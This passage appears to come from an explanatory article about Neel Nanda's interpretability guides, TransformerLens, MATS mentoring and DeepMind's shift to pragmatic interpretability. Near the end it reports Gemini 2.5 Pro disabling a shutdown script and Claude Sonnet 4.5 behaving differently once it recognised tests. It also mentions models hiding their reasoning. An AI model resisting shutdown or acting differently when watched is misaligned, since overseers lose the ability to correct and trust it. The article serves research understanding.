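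Jonah Larson became primary maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026 and released version 3.0 on 17 April. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library now leaves each model's original code in place and attaches hooks to it through an adapter. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0.

The change can cause problems for people who follow older tutorials. The old loader rewrote a model's weights in a tidier form that gave the same predictions but different internal activations. The new one leaves the weights unchanged. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, users should therefore turn on a compatibility mode for analyses that rely on the old form, such as splitting logits among heads.

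Larson had not yet decided how to split a model across several processors under the new system, which matters for very large models. An anonymous 2026 guide to the field's tools recommends TransformerLens for beginners. For models of 405 billion parameters or more, it recommends a rival library, nnsight, which can run them on remote computers. The guide is weak evidence of what researchers use, but the division makes sense, since the experiment above needs only GPT-2 Small.

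### How the list aged

On 19 July 2024, about eighteen months after he began the list, Nanda added a notice calling it "fairly out of date". His main example was that it did not mention sparse autoencoders. He no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems, and hoped to write a second version one day.

The omission affects the largest category most. Nanda had suggested many ways to search for features by examining one neuron at a time, but superposition means that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders gave researchers other units to examine. Nanda came close to this idea in one of his B-rated problems, where he proposed looking for interpretable directions across many neurons at once. The problems about ablation and backup heads remain more relevant because they concern the reliability of a method researchers still use.

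Newcomers kept finding the list anyway. One reader signed up for a problem in the spreadsheet in May 2025, and the TransformerLens 3.0 documentation still includes the list among its key resources for beginners, without mentioning Nanda's notice.

The 2025 paper by Sharkey and colleagues has a similar title but a different purpose. Nanda wrote his list alone and told readers to treat it as his personal opinions. The paper has 29 authors, including researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, and reviews what the whole field should work on: better methods, ways to apply them to practical goals, and the social and policy questions that the research raises. It is useful to a researcher planning several years of work or a funder choosing between approaches, but less useful to a beginner looking for a two-week project.

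## The getting-started guides and the MATS mentoring

Beginners who wanted to try one of the 200 problems still had to decide how much to learn first. Nanda wrote three guides to getting started between 2022 and 2025, one with Jess Smith, and in each he advised readers to stop preparing sooner than they probably would. He also supervised newcomers through MATS, though by 2025 he could take only about eight at a time.

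### Three guides for beginners

The "Barebones" guide of October 2022 lists prerequisites. Nanda and Smith ask for linear algebra, some probability and calculus, Python, and PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks. They ask for the most depth on transformers, because taking one apart requires knowing how its pieces fit together, while much other machine learning work can treat the model as a black box. As a hard exercise they suggest coding and training a tiny GPT-2, and they think anyone who manages it more or less understands the architecture.

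"Concrete Steps", which followed in December, lists what to learn in order and gives success criteria. The reader trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits, studies transformers, and then works through Callum McDougall's tutorials on TransformerLens and induction heads until 80% of the solutions make sense. The glossary is optional, and a rough idea of what 80% of its sections cover is enough. The reader then replicates and extends a paper, tries an easy problem from Nanda's list, or reads around the field. Nanda expected the problem list to be the least gentle of these three options.

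Nanda describes the part on fundamentals as largely an annotated guide to McDougall's tutorials. He must have revised it after December 2022, because it mentions LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in February 2023. The tutorials may therefore have been less prominent at first. They later became part of ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a programming course for people entering AI safety. McDougall was also one of Nanda's co-authors on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

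The third guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, dates from September 2025 and sends readers to ARENA for coding practice. It has three stages. The reader first learns the basics, which should take at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours. The reader then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. In the last stage, the reader works on longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks, and by default drops a project at the end of a sprint unless it looks really promising.

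One early exercise is to make GPT-2 Small sound happier. The reader gets a language model to write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, runs GPT-2 Small on them, and averages the residual stream at a middle layer over each set. The difference between the averages is a steering vector,

$$v = \bar h_{\text{happy}} - \bar h_{\text{sad}},$$

which the reader adds to the stream while the model writes, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. The strength $\alpha$ matters a lot, so the reader tries several values and has another model rate how happy the output is. This is a complete small experiment, and it requires no theory of how GPT-2 represents happiness.

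Nanda's advice on how to learn hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. He still wanted people to write code early, use small models, distrust their own explanations and build a transformer from scratch. The material he recommended changed more. In 2022 he pointed readers to a glossary and a problem list that gave a great deal of space to circuits. In 2025 the techniques he called essential were activation patching, linear probes, using sparse autoencoders, and looking at the texts that most activate part of a model. He also warned about fads, which he described as lines of work that newcomers find in the literature and take up after the work has stopped being productive. He counted small refinements to sparse autoencoders among these fads, including some of his own papers.

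The biggest addition is advice on using language models as study aids. Nanda writes that they struggle to beat experts but often beat novices. He advises readers to paste in the paper or source code they are studying, explain a technique back to the model and ask for corrections. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation. He considers models essential for coding and useful for criticising drafts, but tells readers not to let them write the paper. One weakness of learning this way is that novices are the least likely to notice when the model is wrong.

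### How the MATS stream works

Any number of people can read a guide, but the 2025 guide also tells readers to make finding a mentor a major priority, and mentors are scarce. When Nanda invited applications to his own MATS stream in August 2025, the process had four steps:

1. Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could spend two more hours on a summary, and general study beforehand did not count.
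2. About 32 of them joined a paid five-week online phase. They studied and did small projects part-time for three weeks, then worked full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint.
3. About eight people, chosen largely on their sprints, went on to twelve paid weeks in Berkeley. Each pair wrote a paper and met Nanda for an hour and a half a week.
4. Many then stayed for another 3 to 12 months to finish the paper or write a second one.

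Each pair got about 18 hours of scheduled supervision over the twelve weeks, and supervising four pairs took six hours of Nanda's week. He thinks so little time can help because of what he calls research taste, the judgement to choose a good problem or see that a result has another explanation. People learn this slowly, but a supervisor who has it can apply it in minutes, and the pair does the weeks of coding.

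Nanda encouraged applicants to use language models, since they would use them in real research, but warned that he would reject write-ups that read like "LLM slop". Under MATS's stricter general admissions rules, given on its *Summer 2026* page, applicants may not use a language model to write any part of an application unless a form or test allows it.

About three quarters of the people in the online phase went no further. Nanda warned that some found the competition very stressful, and that the phase was unstructured, with his time split among more than 30 participants.

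The call for summer 2026 kept the same numbers. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) listed the online phase as 2 February to 6 March and the research phase as 1 June to 21 August. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors that summer, so Nanda's eight or so fellows would have been about one in fifteen. The newest general call, *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* (2026), offers fellows $6,400 a month for twelve weeks from January 2027, with housing, meals and travel paid.

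### What the scholars produced

By August 2025, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in about three years. He had supervised more than 30 MATS papers. By his count, 15 had been accepted at top conferences, and many of the rest were too recent to have finished peer review. Seven alumni did interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. By 2026, he had mentored about 60 scholars, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page.

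The four cohorts before the August 2025 call included nine current or recent PhD students in machine learning, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, three master's students in machine learning and three independent researchers. The other six were a physics PhD student, two postdocs, two quantitative traders and a former entrepreneur. In one cohort, five of the eight had almost no experience of mechanistic interpretability. Others, such as Arthur Conmy, had several papers when they joined. Conmy now leads a team under Nanda at DeepMind and runs his own MATS stream. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* page lists Joseph Bloom as a scholar from an earlier cohort. He maintained TransformerLens for a time and now heads model transparency at the AI Security Institute.

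A project by the scholars Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin is an example of the research the stream supports. They compared a reasoning model with a base model to find out what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length before answering. The base model had not had this training. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe the project's steps in simplified form.

Venhoff and Arcuschin took text written by the reasoning model and measured, at every token, how much the two models' predictions differed. Their measure was the KL divergence,

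$$D = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $v$. It is zero if the models agree exactly. Suppose there are only two possible continuations and the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 50%. If the base model gives it 45%, $D$ is about 0.005. If the base model gives it 1%, $D$ is about 1.6.

The models barely differed on most tokens. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When Venhoff and Arcuschin had the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. They concluded that the base model might already be able to backtrack and only fail to do so at the right times.

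To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. At those moments, a steering vector pushed the base model to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supports the idea that timing matters. However, the steering vector may have supplied some ability as well as a signal to backtrack, and the remaining gap may depend on skills the base model lacks.

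### How much the mentoring added

The publication record doesn't show how much difference the mentoring made, because Nanda chose people who already looked likely to do well. Let $Y_1$ be what a person achieves with the mentoring and $Y_0$ what the same person would have achieved without it. The average gap between scholars and rejected applicants is then

$$E[Y_1 \mid \text{in}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{out}] = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{in}] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid \text{in}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{out}]\big).$$

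The first term on the right is the effect of the mentoring on the people who received it. The bracket is the head start they had anyway, which is probably large because Nanda sees up to 20 hours of research from each applicant and two weeks of full-time work from each finalist. That is a good way to find people who can write a paper in twelve weeks, but the better it works, the less we can learn about his teaching from their papers.

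MATS fellow selection (2026), an unsigned analysis of admissions data, found that the information in applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so these figures don't show that selection matters little. Applications can predict poorly within that group even if there is a large gap between the group and everyone MATS rejected.

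A companion analysis, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, covers 23 of Nanda's trainees who were also in MATS's general pool for summer 2026. Fourteen of them failed the central scoring, yet at least one research stream put 8 of those 14 on its ranked list of candidates. That is 57%, compared with 19% of everyone who reached the final stage on the main technical track. Nanda may have spotted talent that the scoring did not capture, or his training may have improved these people. The stream that ranked them may also have been his own, in which case the figure mostly reflects his own opinion of his trainees.

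People who narrowly missed the research phase would make a better comparison group. In one cohort, Nanda helped eight to ten people who did only the online phase write papers from their sprints, and five found other MATS mentors through the online phase. Those who wrote papers could evidently do publishable work without the twelve-week research phase, though with some of his help. The median participant rated the online phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, but this is a guess by people who had chosen to take part.

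Nanda was struck by how much stronger his scholars had become within six months, and he attributed a good part of the change to the better language models that later scholars could use.

### The pragmatic turn

Nanda's view of the field changed while he was teaching it. By mid-2024 he had become more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability, and in the 2025 guide he calls the dream of completely reverse-engineering a model "basically doomed". He thinks models have some understandable high-level structure that drives important behaviour, along with a very long tail of minor heuristics. Researchers can often ignore the tail, but then they can't offer guarantees or claim to have understood most of the model.

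His team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025. Some of the reasons Nanda, Engels and colleagues give are technical. Superposition remained a problem, sparse autoencoders left persistent errors, and models compensated for ablated parts, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. Newer models also write thousands of tokens of reasoning and use outside tools, while most interpretability techniques examine a single pass through the network. Models had also begun to do things worth explaining for safety reasons, such as recognising when they were being tested.

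The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was especially discouraging. It had spent much of 2024 on them, judging progress by how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a few features, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the method to become useful. The team learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

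The autoencoders did help researchers find things they weren't looking for. Two MATS scholars, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, came across features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. By steering with these features, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have replied that it didn't know, or make it reply that way to an easy question.

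The team now recommends checking research against a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a problem expected with future ones. For example, scholars Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. As a proxy task, they tried to stop a model from learning a cue present in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by ablating the directions in the model's activations for the unwanted concept.

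Another example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of certain safety tests but was also good at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition from the model's activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Sometimes the team investigated a model without looking inside it. While working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

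Under this approach, the team no longer uses toy models or GPT-2 Small, both recommended in Nanda's early guides, as good defaults for research. Their quirks may not carry over to advanced systems. The 2025 guide still uses GPT-2 Small for practice.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao argues that researchers are still making progress towards fully understanding networks, citing work on simpler and more faithful circuits. Gao compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing values, which can take many experiments, and full understanding to using a debugger. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming.

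The Gemini case was easy in this respect because the model's written reasoning revealed the confusion. The written reasoning of a model that hid its aims would be less helpful. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes Gao's worry more pressing. But the activation monitoring that Anthropic now prioritises may not require a full account of how the model works.

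Others objected to letting tasks guide research. One commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used, and that asking for practical results within ten years steers people away from important science. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) similarly argues that researchers who judge their work by tasks will stop trying to understand models. Nanda and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They warn that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and they say curiosity can lead to good research if people set a time limit and test what they find.

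More recent work challenges one of the technical reasons for the turn. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are also predictable and can be described concisely.

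If this is right, Nanda's old suggestions for studying individual neurons will look better than they did when sparse autoencoders became the dominant method. But Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and readable neurons would not by themselves explain a model that reasons over thousands of tokens.

### Did too many newcomers choose interpretability?

Some critics think the guides and mentoring helped draw too many people into one part of AI safety. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie raised this objection in a 2023 essay. After the DeepMind team announced its change of direction, a commenter who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems wrote that the approach had been "so dominant for years" and that its disappointing results were foreseeable. The commenter partly blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah.

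In his 2025 guide, Nanda concedes some of this. He still calls the field neglected, but he means that 99% of machine learning researchers ignore it. Within AI safety, he names two areas that seem neglected by comparison: AI control, which aims to keep systems safe even if they are misaligned, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. He suggests that readers motivated by safety consider these first, advice that people who followed his 2022 guides did not get from him when they started.

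The DeepMind team's main defence is that people who have learned to test explanations of a model's behaviour can also investigate deception or audit new systems, whether or not they use the model's activations. The careers of Bloom and others at the AI Security Institute fit this claim, but the success of a few alumni doesn't show what happened to everyone who read the guides.

It is also unclear what the newcomers would have done otherwise. Interpretability may have drawn them away from control or oversight, where they were needed more, or it may have brought in people who would have stayed out of safety research. Nanda says some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed the research task so much that they decided to pursue a research career, so the route brought in at least a few people who might not have come. Those who join his stream now may never do mechanistic interpretability in the original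 sense, since MATS lists reading and editing a model's written reasoning among the stream's possible methods.
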